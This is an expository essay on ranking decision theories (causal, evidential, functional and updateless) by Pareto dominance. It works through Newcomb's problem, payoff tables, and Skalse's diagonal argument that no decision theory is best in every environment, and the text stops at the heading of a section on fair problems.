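# Ranking decision theories by Pareto dominance

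## What does it mean for one decision theory to dominate another?

A decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a decision problem (what the agent can do, what the agent believes, and how much each result is worth) and returns the permitted choice or choices. Philosophers have proposed several such rules. They agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about stranger ones, where somebody has predicted the agent's choice in advance, or where the choice is a symptom of a condition the agent cannot change.

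One way to rank decision theories is by how well off their followers end up. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare theories by the utility agents achieve with them. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) asks whether the followers of any one theory could always be at least as well off as everyone else.

Pareto dominance is the most cautious test of this kind. One theory Pareto-dominates another if its followers do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The idea comes from welfare economics, where one allocation of goods Pareto-dominates another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) describes the general structure as a set of objects, a set of situations, and a payoff for each object in each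 situation. In the welfare case, the objects are allocations and the situations are people, while in ranking decision theories, the objects are theories and the situations are environments.

Decision theorists also use "dominance" to compare acts, and the two uses are easy to confuse. An agent can pick the dominant act and still end up much poorer than agents who follow a different theory.

### Acts, states, outcomes and environments

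Textbooks divide a decision problem into acts (the agent's options), states (the external circumstances that determine what each act leads to) and outcomes (the results). The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that the standard layout since Leonard Savage's 1954 work has been a table with acts as rows and states as columns. *Modelling Rational Agents*, a chapter of lecture notes, opens with ten miners in a flooding mine. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but the agent does not know which and has only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither kills only the shortest.

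To choose, an agent normally needs utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) and credences (degrees of belief in each state). An act's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by credence. The same notes describe a wild mushroom that the agent thinks is 80% likely to be edible. Eating it has utility +1 if it is edible and −100 if it is deadly, while going hungry has utility −1 either way. The expected utility of eating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, far below −1, so the agent should leave the mushroom alone.

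If one act leads to a better outcome than another in every state, it dominates the other, and the agent can choose it whatever their credences about the states. This reasoning works only if the choice of act does not affect which state obtains, a condition that is central to Newcomb's problem. *Modelling Rational Agents* illustrates the mistake of ignoring this condition with a student who takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states. Not studying is more fun in both states, so it appears to dominate studying. But the reasoning fails because whether the student passes depends on whether they study.

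An environment is a decision problem together with the rule that determines the agent's payoff from what the agent does, what others predict the agent will do, or what the agent is. In a game against a predictor, the environment includes both the table of outcomes for each act in each state and the way the predictor brings those states about.

A policy is a fixed mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does. Choosing a policy differs importantly from choosing an act when others respond to the policy itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a blackmailer who has read a stock-trading program's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has a virus that will cost him and the program at least $150 million each unless the program wires him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay.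 Once the virus is out, the program loses less by paying than by refusing. But a program whose policy is to refuse never receives the threat and loses nothing, while one whose policy is to pay loses $100 million.

### Four decision theories

Four theories recur in this debate, and in all of them the agent maximises expected value. They differ over which facts the agent should hold fixed when weighing an option and which should vary with the choice.

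Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats each act as a piece of evidence and picks the one that goes with the highest expected value. Formally, she maximises E(V | act = a, observations = x), an ordinary conditional expectation of the value V. The theory goes back to Richard Jeffrey, and Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, presents it as an improvement on Savage's because it applies to states whose probability depends on the act. Its best-known difficulty is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The standard EDT agent refrains anyway, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Some refined versions of EDT let her smoke, but those versions also change what she does in Newcomb's problem.)

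Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. She maximises E(V | do(act = a), observations = x), where Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets the act to a. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the operator cuts the links between the act and its causes and then traces the act's consequences. Everything the act does not cause stays as it was. A CDT agent therefore smokes in the lesion case, since smoking does nothing to the lesion. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT the modern academic standard.

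Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output that would be best if every instance of her decision function gave it. They compare these instances to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but anyone who understands calculators would expect them to show the same number if both are working. The agent should think of her own choice and the output of a predictor's accurate model of her in the same way. FDT therefore calculates expected value by intervening on the function instead of the physical act: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where P is her probability distribution and G is a map of what depends on what. The map is the weak point, because Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for constructing it, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary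 Environment* (2020) lists this gap as FDT's biggest open problem.

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that looks best from the standpoint it had before observing anything, and then carries it out. Wei Dai proposed UDT in a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He described an algorithm that must choose an output, given access to its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) U(h), where h runs over possible histories of the world, M(f, h) is the probability of h if the algorithm implements f, and U(h) is how good h is. It finds the mapping f\* with the highest EU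 before looking at any input, and returns f\*(X) when it receives X. FDT is closely related to UDT, since agents also choose between policies in the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer.

### Newcomb's problem

The case that separates these theories most sharply comes from Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). It involves a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. In the usual version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in box B if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing, so the agent's choice cannot change what the boxes contain.

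| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Down each column, two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000. With the contents of the boxes fixed, it strictly dominates one-boxing.

Suppose, though, that the predictor never errs. Then every one-boxer finds box B full and leaves with $1,000,000, every two-boxer finds it empty and leaves with $1,000, and the other two outcomes in the table never occur. If the predictor is instead right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × p and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). At 99% accuracy, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000, the figures in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). One-boxers average more whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

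EDT and FDT agents one-box on these numbers for different reasons. An EDT agent takes one-boxing as good evidence about the contents of the box. An FDT agent supposes that her decision function outputs "one-box" and lets the prediction vary with that output. A UDT agent also one-boxes, because one-boxing is the better policy. A CDT agent assigns some probability q to the box being full. Her act cannot change q, so she compares $1,000,000 × q for one-boxing with $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 for two-boxing and takes both boxes. Nozick found that nearly everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. Philosophers were still divided half a century later. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

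Part of the disagreement is over which states belong in the table. If the columns are instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither dominates. An evidential theorist can object to the original columns because the probability that the box is full varies with the choice. A causal theorist can object to the new ones because the box is already full or empty, so the agent's act makes the prediction right or wrong. Both require the states to be independent of the acts, which is the condition the student with the exam broke, but they disagree about whether that independence is causal or probabilistic.

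The comparison between theories avoids that quarrel because it holds the predictor's rule fixed and changes the agent, and the contents of the box change with the agent. It is therefore consistent to say that the CDT follower picks the dominant act and that CDT does worse than EDT in Newcomb's environment. The one-boxer's million does not refute the dominance argument about acts, because her box was already full and she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Philosophers dispute whether the problem is a fair test of CDT, but they agree on the winnings.

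### Payoffs for theories

V(T, E) is the expected payoff of an agent who follows theory T in environment E, where dollars can stand in for utility. This expectation averages over chance within the environment, so when Newcomb's predictor is 99% accurate, V(CDT, Newcomb) is $11,000 and V(EDT, Newcomb) is $990,000.

V depends on assumptions that the notation doesn't show. A theory that permits more than one choice has no single V until somebody specifies how its followers break the tie. By Skalse's strict standard, a theory that merely allows its followers to pick the worse option does not ensure that they do well. V also depends on the agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares test only agents whose model of the situation is accurate, since giving an agent a model of checkers when she is playing chess would reveal little about her decision-making. Even with an accurate model, an EDT agent's payoff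 can depend on her initial beliefs about what she will do. If she is certain at the outset that she will take both boxes, taking one has probability zero for her, so she has no conditional expectation for it and takes both.

Skalse separates three senses in which two agents can face the same environment. Their situations are physically equivalent if they have the same states and acts, with the same consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Suppose an EDT follower and a CDT follower are each in Newcomb's problem, and each knows which theory she follows. Each can work out what she will take, and from that what box B probably holds, so their beliefs differ. If facing the same environment requires epistemic equivalence, the two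 face different problems, and the gap in their winnings doesn't rank the theories. The definition of V(T, E) requires only the same rule and the same observations, so the agents' beliefs about themselves can differ. That seems the right choice for comparing theories by results, but a philosopher who rejects it will reject most rankings of this sort.

Given a set of theories and a set of environments, the definitions are short:

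- T weakly dominates T′ if V(T, E) ≥ V(T′, E) in every environment and V(T, E) > V(T′, E) in at least one. This is Pareto dominance.
- T strictly dominates T′ if V(T, E) > V(T′, E) in every environment.
- T is undominated if no rival weakly dominates it. Economists also say "Pareto optimal", and statisticians say "admissible".
- T is best if V(T, E) ≥ V(T′, E) for every rival T′ in every environment.

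Authors use the word "strict" differently. Curello and colleagues use it as above, for superiority in every situation. When they write a theory's payoffs as a list, with one number per situation, u ≫ v means that u strictly dominates v. Their u > v means that u is at least as high as v in every situation and higher in at least one, which is weak dominance. Some writers read the ordinary "greater than" sign as a mark of strictness and so call weak dominance strict. Definitions of "dominates" also vary. In *Modelling Rational Agents*, an act dominates another only if it is better in every state, while Yudkowsky and Soares require only that it be sometimes better and never worse.

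### Three theories in three environments

A small example, with invented payoffs, separates all of these notions.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Theory B | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Theory C | 4 | 9 | 5 |

A weakly dominates B because it does better in E1 and equally well in E2 and E3. Those ties mean it does not strictly dominate B. A and C cannot be compared, since A is ahead in E1 and C is ahead in E2. B and C cannot be compared for the same reason. A and C are therefore both undominated, but neither is best, because A falls short of C's 9 in E2 and C falls short of A's 10 in E1.

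Every theory gets a payoff of 5 in E3, so no theory on the list strictly dominates another. The same is true for any collection that includes even one environment where all theories get the same payoff. Strict dominance is therefore nearly useless for comparing theories over a wide range of problems, and such comparisons use weak dominance instead.

Being best is also much harder than being undominated. A finite set always contains an undominated theory, because if we start with any theory and keep moving to one that weakly dominates it, we can never return to an earlier theory and must eventually stop. No similar argument guarantees a best theory, which would have to weakly dominate every other theory except those that match it everywhere.

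The real theories fit the same kind of table. In the smoking lesion case, Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. Write s for the expected value of survival, which is the same for everyone because the lesion does not respond to anybody's decision theory. Their other main case is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue an agent from the desert only if she judges that the agent will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. She detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. By their account, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay once they are safe, so the driver usually leaves them, while FDT agents pay and usually get the ride. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest passengers equally often, the expected payoffs are these:

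| | Newcomb (99%) | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | s + $1,000 | −$990,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | s | −$990,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | s + $1,000 | −$10,990 |

Neither CDT nor EDT dominates the other, because EDT does $979,000 better in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 worse in the smoking lesion problem. FDT weakly dominates both, so it is the best of the three over these three environments, which is a substantial point in its favour. But FDT's proponents chose to discuss these problems, and dominance is always relative to the list of environments. Adding one environment in which CDT did better than FDT, even slightly, would end FDT's dominance over CDT. If each of two theories beats the other somewhere, however, adding environments can never make one dominate the other.

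### What the ordering leaves out

Weak dominance gives a partial order. It is transitive. If X weakly dominates Y and Y weakly dominates Z, then X weakly dominates Z, because X does at least as well as Z everywhere and better wherever X beats Y. No theory dominates itself, and no two theories dominate each other. Unlike a ranking of people by height, the order is incomplete, so it leaves many pairs of theories unranked. Unranked theories are not necessarily equally good. For example, A and C in the first table are unranked, but they are not tied in a sense that would make an agent indifferent between them.

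Dominance depends only on which payoff is higher in each environment, not on how much higher it is. If A's payoff in E1 were ten million instead of 10, A would still fail to dominate C because of E2, and if it were 8.01, A would still dominate B. Payoffs can be rescaled differently in each environment without changing the dominance relations between individual theories, as long as their order within each environment stays the same.

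The sizes of payoffs do matter if the comparison allows mixtures. Under Curello and colleagues' standard definition, an object is undominated only if no random mixture of objects dominates it. Add a theory D with payoffs (6, 5, 5). Neither A nor C dominates D, but tossing a fair coin between them does, because it gives average payoffs of (7, 5.5, 5). Now replace every payoff with its logarithm, which compresses large gains, and no mixture of the listed theories dominates D. This illustrates their main theorem, that transformations that make an agent more averse to risk within each situation can add objects to the undominated set but never remove them. Mixing decision theories is odd when a predictor is present, though, because she may respond to the coin toss itself, and then the payoff need not be the average of the two. The definitions listed earlier therefore compare theories one at a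 time.

Dominance ignores how likely each environment is, as well as how much better one theory does than another. If E1 came up once in a billion cases and E2 in all the rest, A and C would still be incomparable, although almost anyone would prefer to follow C. The definition of V(T, E) uses probabilities within an environment, such as the predictor's 1% error rate, but doesn't assign weights to the environments themselves.

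The modeller has some freedom in deciding what counts as a single environment. For example, a coin toss between E1 and E2 could be treated as one new environment, in which A would average 6 and C would average 6.5. These averages assume that the toss doesn't change each theory's choices in E1 and E2. An agent who doesn't learn the result may have to act differently, and then her payoffs can't be taken from the original columns.

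### Told and untold

The miners case shows how much this matters. We can treat "the miners are in A" and "the miners are in B" as two environments and count the survivors in each.

| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory told which environment it faces | 10 | 10 |
| Always block A | 10 | 0 |
| Always block B | 0 | 10 |
| Always block neither | 9 | 9 |

The told theory takes a description of the environment as input, so an agent who follows it always blocks the right shaft. The bottom three rows are policies for an agent without that description. She sees the same thing in both cases, so she must do the same thing in both. None of these three policies dominates another, and none is best. Dominance does not use probabilities, though they would help her choose. For example, blocking A saves more miners on average once she is over 90% sure that the miners are in A. The told theory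 is the best on the list, and it strictly dominates "always block neither".

The told theory's follower has information that the others lack, so that win does not show better reasoning. *Modelling Rational Agents* states that the rational choice is the one that makes sense given the agent's information. A fair comparison is therefore among told theories or among untold policies.

A middle option like "block neither" is not always available. In *How can we compare decision theories?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter describes a being who asks whether the agent prefers red or blue and pays a million dollars if the answer matches the being's own taste. An agent who knows that taste collects the million every time, while one who doesn't gets nothing from beings who prefer the color she didn't choose.

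Most of the literature on Newcomb's problem deals with agents who are told what environment they are in. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes "a description of an environment and one of the agents within" and identifies that agent's best available action. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* likewise gives the decision function the whole structure of the problem as its input. An agent can be told its environment without being told the state. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent knows the predictor's rule and her accuracy but not what is in box B.

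Theories of learning agents are more often about policies that aren't told which environment they are in. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* models the agent as a program that exchanges actions and perceptions with its environment. It distinguishes the expected reward of a given program from that of an ideal agent that maximises reward for that particular environment. The gap between the two is the expected reward a policy loses by not being tailored to that environment.

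Observations can close the gap between an agent following a policy and an agent told which environment it is in. If each environment produces a distinct first observation, a policy can assign a different act to each one, so its follower can do whatever the told agent would do. If two environments look identical up to the moment of choice, no policy can treat them differently. UDT falls between these extremes. In McAllister's formula, the algorithm starts with a probability for each possible history under each mapping, which specifies how the possibilities depend on its policy. It is not told which history is actual, and it chooses f\* before looking at any input, so it may accept a loss in one history for a larger gain in another.

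## Can any decision theory be best in every environment?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma gives a short argument that no strategy does best in every environment. In a single round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this example, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the iterated game, the same two players meet for many rounds (ten here), and a strategy determines what a player does in each round given the moves so far.

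No strategy can get the best possible score against both Always Defect, which defects in every round, and Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on. The best possible score against Always Defect is 10, and a strategy that ever cooperates gets at most 9. The best possible score against Grim is 32, from cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round. A strategy that opens with defection gets 5 points against Grim in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most 14. So whichever move a strategy opens with, it falls short against at least one of the two opponents, and a strategy that opens with a coin toss falls short, on average, against both.

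*How can we compare decision theories?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, gives this argument and asks whether something similar holds for decision theories. The argument doesn't carry over directly. The two opponents look identical before the first round, and a player who knew which one she faced could score the full 10 or 32. A decision theory, however, takes a description of the environment as input. To show that no decision theory is best, we need an environment where a theory's followers do worse than someone else even though they know exactly what they are facing.

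### The 2010 envelopes

The poster proposed two such environments. Both involve Omega, LessWrong writers' name for a being who can simulate or predict agents almost perfectly. Omega lets the agent take one of two envelopes, left or right. The right envelope always holds $1,000.

In the billion-dollar version, the left envelope holds $1 billion if and only if the agent is not using decision theory A to choose. A's followers can get at most $1,000, while anyone else can get the billion. A problem like this can be built against any theory, but it is too easy, because Omega pays agents based on the theory they use. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, made the same point with "Alphabetic Decision Theory", whose followers take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It wins if Omega gives its followers $1,000 and tortures everyone else for a year. Oesterheld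 and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, conclude from such problems that it is unrealistic to expect a decision theory to get the maximum payoff in all circumstances.

The million-dollar version is meant to work without inspecting the agent's reasoning. If theories A and B differ, their followers choose differently in some scenario. Omega simulates the agent in that scenario and puts $1 million in the left envelope only if she chooses as B recommends. A's followers find that envelope empty and get only $1,000.

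Here Omega responds to the agent's behaviour in a different problem. Commenters objected that the simulated agent did not know a million dollars depended on her choice, so her loss comes from missing information and not from a flaw in her theory. If she had known, she could have weighed the chance of meeting Omega later against what was at stake in the original scenario. Another commenter noted that Omega could just as well pay $1 billion to agents who had recited a particular list of prime numbers in the original scenario, and followers of nearly every theory would miss out. I think the objection is right as far as it goes, because the agent lacks information here just as she does in the iterated game.

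 A stronger counterexample would pay for what the agent does in the problem in front of her, and would tell her everything about it.

### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse gives a construction of that kind. He supposes, for contradiction, that there is a theory XDT whose followers do at least as well as any other agent in every fair problem. He then builds a problem, DP(XDT), in which they don't. An agent may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows this rule.

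XDT has to permit something, which leaves three cases.

| XDT permits | Opaque box | XDT's followers get | Followers of a rival theory can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000, by taking the opaque box |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000, by taking the transparent box |
| Either box | Empty | $0 to $1,000 | $1,000, by taking the transparent box |

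If XDT recommends a single box, its followers end up exactly $1,000 behind the followers of a theory that recommends the other one. Even if that rival theory does badly in every other environment, this one loss is enough to stop XDT from being best in every environment.

The case where XDT permits both boxes takes more care, because its followers may behave differently from one another. A follower who takes the opaque box with probability p expects $1,000 × (1 − p), while a theory that requires the transparent box guarantees the full $1,000. If XDT permits p = 0, a follower who happens to choose that way does as well as anyone, but following XDT didn't ensure it. (Skalse also discusses a theory that permits taking the opaque box for certain, among other options, and there he puts $2,000 in the box. That contradicts his own rule, under which the box is empty. His conclusion, that merely following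 XDT is not sufficient, survives the correction.)

The assumption that XDT always permits something excludes a few theories. Ratificationism, which Skalse traces to Jeffrey, permits only ratifiable options, which are roughly those the agent would still endorse on learning that she had chosen them. Some problems have no ratifiable option, so ratificationism permits no choice in them. A theory like this avoids the argument, but only because it gives no advice in such problems.

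A CDT agent, for example, takes the opaque box if she thinks it is probably full, and the transparent box if she thinks the opaque one is probably empty. In DP(CDT), the opaque box is empty if she takes it and holds $2,000 if she takes the transparent box instead. Because what CDT permits depends on her prior, Skalse makes the prior part of the problem. The opaque box holds $2,000 if the theory does not permit agents with that prior to take it.

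An FDT agent facing DP(FDT) reasons that if her decision function outputs "opaque", the opaque box is empty, so she takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. A CDT agent facing DP(FDT) can follow the same reasoning to conclude that FDT permits only the transparent box. She infers that the opaque box is full and leaves with $2,000. FDT weakly dominates CDT over Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker, but not when DP(FDT) is added to the list.

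Causal theorists can't use their standard defence from Newcomb's problem here. James Joyce argues that one-boxers seem to do better only because the predictor gave them better options. In DP(XDT), everyone chooses from the same boxes with the same contents. Whoever sets up the boxes only has to compute what XDT permits, not predict anyone's choice. That computation must be possible if agents can use XDT.

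The follower's loss isn't due to ignorance either, since the rule and XDT together determine what is in the opaque box. But she can't profit from knowing this while following XDT. If XDT treated the opaque box being full as a reason to take it, XDT would permit taking it, and the box would be empty.

### Patching the theory

An obvious repair is to add an exception. Suppose X is a theory that permits only the transparent box in DP(X). Let X+ agree with X everywhere except in DP(X), where it requires the opaque box. Followers of X+ collect the $2,000 that X's followers missed. But X+ is itself a decision theory, so there is a problem DP(X+), which calls for another exception and another theory, X++. If X would take the transparent box in all three problems, the payoffs are these:

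| | DP(X) | DP(X+) | DP(X++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| X+ | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| X++ | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The highest available payoff in each column is $2,000, and every theory gets less than that in the problem built from its own output. These results lie on the table's diagonal, which is why such problems are called diagonal. Adding a general exception to a theory ("in any diagonal problem, take the box worth more") doesn't help, because the new theory has its own diagonal problem, where whichever box it chooses is worth less than the other.

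A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable, and adding that sentence as an axiom leaves a new one unprovable. The same commenter noted that an agent might escape the problem if it had computing power that Omega lacks, because Omega couldn't simulate the agent and so couldn't build a diagonal problem for it. Another participant doubted that the analogy was exact. The discussion was informal, but later work proved a version of the result in provability logic.

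### Tossing a coin

Perhaps XDT's followers should make themselves unpredictable. One commenter in the same thread described a problem where this works. Omega simulates the agent and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent did not choose. An agent who chooses predictably gets nothing. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin that Omega can't predict, she gets $50 on average, and no other agent can do better. Another commenter thought such situations were common in ordinary life, such as when choosing the combination for a safe that a thief will try to open by guessing.

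A coin toss would also keep XDT from being beaten in a weaker version of Skalse's problem, in which Omega runs XDT once and leaves the opaque box empty only if that run ends with taking it. If XDT required a fair coin toss, the opaque box would hold $2,000 half the time. It would be worth $1,000 on average, the same as the transparent box, so no rival could beat XDT. In Skalse's actual problem, however, the contents depend on what XDT permits, not on how one toss lands. A theory that requires the coin toss permits taking the opaque box with probability one half, so the box is empty and the theory's followers average $500. Followers of a theory that requires the transparent box get $1,000.

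The forum user drnickbone, who wrote *Problematic Problems for TDT*, designed a problem to defeat randomisation. TDT (timeless decision theory) is Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Omega presents ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1 million, and the agent may take only one. Beforehand, Omega worked out how likely a TDT agent facing this problem was to take each box, and put the money in the least likely one. If several boxes tied, Omega used the lowest-numbered one.

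Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above one tenth. The least likely box therefore has at most a 10% chance of being taken, and a TDT agent can expect at most $100,000. She achieves this by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and anyone who isn't a TDT agent can work this out and take it. The TDT agent would win a third of the time with three boxes and one time in a thousand with a thousand boxes, while her rivals would still always win. A commenter pointed out that the same construction works against any theory.

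The rivals' advantage depends on the rule for breaking ties. If Omega broke the ten-way tie at random, the rivals wouldn't know where the money was either, and everyone would have a 10% chance. A related objection is that Omega may be unable to tell when the probabilities are exactly equal. If it can only estimate them by running the simulation many times, sampling error will decide which box looks least likely, and nobody outside can predict the result. drnickbone replied that Omega could inspect the program and prove the probabilities equal, or treat them as equal if a billion runs showed no significant difference. That seems adequate for a thought experiment, but it means Omega must know the agent's probabilities, and a simulated choice alone isn't enough.

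A predictor can also punish an agent for randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this using a problem they call Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A CDT buyer always thinks that at least one box has a 50% or better chance of holding $3, so this buyer takes a box and loses 25 cents on average. The buyer could instead make an average profit by choosing between the boxes with an unpredictable coin toss. But if the seller can see the buyer take out a coin, she can empty both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict its choice, whatever decision theory it runs.

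### Are the agents facing the same problem?

Skalse offers several replies to his argument. One is to exclude DP(XDT) as unfair, which would require a principle that doesn't also exclude problems we want to keep. Another is that followers of XDT and its rival, YDT, don't really face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes physical, experiential and epistemic equivalence. The agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent, because the boxes and the agents' observations are the same, but they are not epistemically equivalent if the agents know which theories they follow. An XDT agent is certain that if she takes the opaque box while following XDT, it is empty, whereas a YDT agent can consider taking it without learning anything about what XDT permits.

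Commenters made much the same objection to another of drnickbone's problems, in which Omega sets up Newcomb's two boxes but fills box B according to what a simulated TDT agent did in this same problem. A TDT agent sees that her choice and the simulated agent's must match, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can predict that the simulated agent took one box, so they take both and get $1,001,000. The objection is that everyone except the TDT agent knows they are not the simulated agent. She lacks that information because of the theory she follows, not because of anything she chose.

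Some participants looked for a way for TDT programs to get the extra $1,000 in the Newcomb variant where Omega simulates one of them. Imagine two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a comment in the source code giving the program's name. If Omega announces that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he isn't the simulation and take both boxes. drnickbone worried that programs which distinguish themselves by such a small difference would also stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. A defender of the idea answered that the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric between Alice and Bob, while the Newcomb variant is not, so the programs could treat the two cases differently. Even if that works, Alice still misses out on the extra $1,000, and Omega can simulate Bob next time.

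A variant from the follow-up discussion removes much of the basis for the complaint that Omega singles out TDT. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so box B is full half the time. A real TDT agent averages $500,000 and a real CDT agent averages $501,000. The two kinds of agent are equally likely to be simulated, and each has the same reason to wonder whether she is the simulation.

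Requiring epistemic equivalence would still block the comparison, but only when the agents can predict their own choices. Skalse notes that CDT and EDT agents who can't predict their own actions could be facing the same Newcomb problem, and the same should be true of DP(XDT). If neither agent knows which theory she follows or has worked out what XDT permits, they can assign the same probability to the opaque box being full. The box's contents don't change, so the XDT follower still does worse. It would be odd for a theory to count as best only when its followers know that they follow it.

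### The right choice and the larger payoff

The remaining reply is that XDT chooses correctly in DP(XDT) even though a rival's followers get more. A rational choice can pay less than an irrational one, and winning the lottery doesn't show that buying the ticket was rational. Skalse notes that the lottery comparison doesn't quite fit, because an agent in DP(XDT) has enough information to work out what is in the boxes. A better version of the reply is that XDT should recommend the transparent box because its followers then get $1,000, whereas they would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box.

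But YDT's followers don't seem to be making a mistake when they take the opaque box and collect $2,000. If both choices are right, the rational choice in the same situation depends on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse doesn't know how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems after all.

Whatever we make of that difficulty, the reply does point to two different standards. We can compare a theory's followers with the most that any agent could get in the environment. Or we can compare them with the most they themselves could get if their theory recommended something else and everything that depends on its recommendation changed too. One of the commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* drew this distinction as "winning as much as possible" against "winning the most out of all possible agents". It separates the diagonal problems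 from the usual complaints about CDT:

| Environment and theory | Followers get | Most its followers could get | Most any agent could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb (99%), CDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Adversarial Offer without a coin, CDT | −$0.25 | $0 | $0 |
| DP(FDT), FDT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Ten boxes, TDT | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Simulated TDT agent, TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
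| Coin decides whom to simulate, TDT | $500,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

In the top two rows, CDT's followers would do better if CDT recommended something else, but in the other rows no change of recommendation would help. For instance, if TDT recommended taking both boxes in the coin variant, box B would always be empty and TDT's followers would get $1,000. CDT agents do slightly better there only because TDT agents choose differently.

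A theory seems defective if it delivers less than it could have, but perhaps not if it only delivers less than some other agent could get. A causal theorist will reject the middle column, though, because filling it in requires asking what would follow if a theory had a different output from its actual one. FDT's proponents have no general method for answering that kind of question. And the definition of a best theory uses the right-hand column, so XDT can choose perfectly well in DP(XDT) and still not be best.

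### No best theory, but possibly better ones

Skalse's argument therefore shows that no theory is best if every theory permits at least one choice, the environments include each theory's diagonal problem, and the rivals include a theory that chooses differently in that problem. The argument leaves open whether any theory dominates another.

The patched theories are an example of dominance. X+ differs from X only in DP(X), where its followers do better. Suppose that the payoff in every environment on the list depends only on what the agent does, or is predicted to do, in that environment. Then followers of X and X+ get the same payoff everywhere else, including in DP(X+), where both take the transparent box. So X+ weakly dominates X, X++ weakly dominates X+, and so on. An infinite collection need not contain an undominated theory, and this one doesn't, because each theory is dominated by its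 successor. Many of the theories can therefore be ranked against each other even though none is best.

The million-dollar envelope would undo these comparisons. Suppose Omega simulates the agent in DP(X) and rewards her if she took the transparent box there. X's followers get $1 million and X+'s followers get $1,000, so neither theory dominates the other. If the list includes enough environments that any behaviour can be rewarded, every policy is undominated. The 2010 poster concluded that one decision theory can be better than another only for certain classes of problems. Whether X or X+ is better than the other depends on whether an environment may pay an agent for what she would have done in a different one.

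## Does limiting the comparison to fair problems restore a winner?

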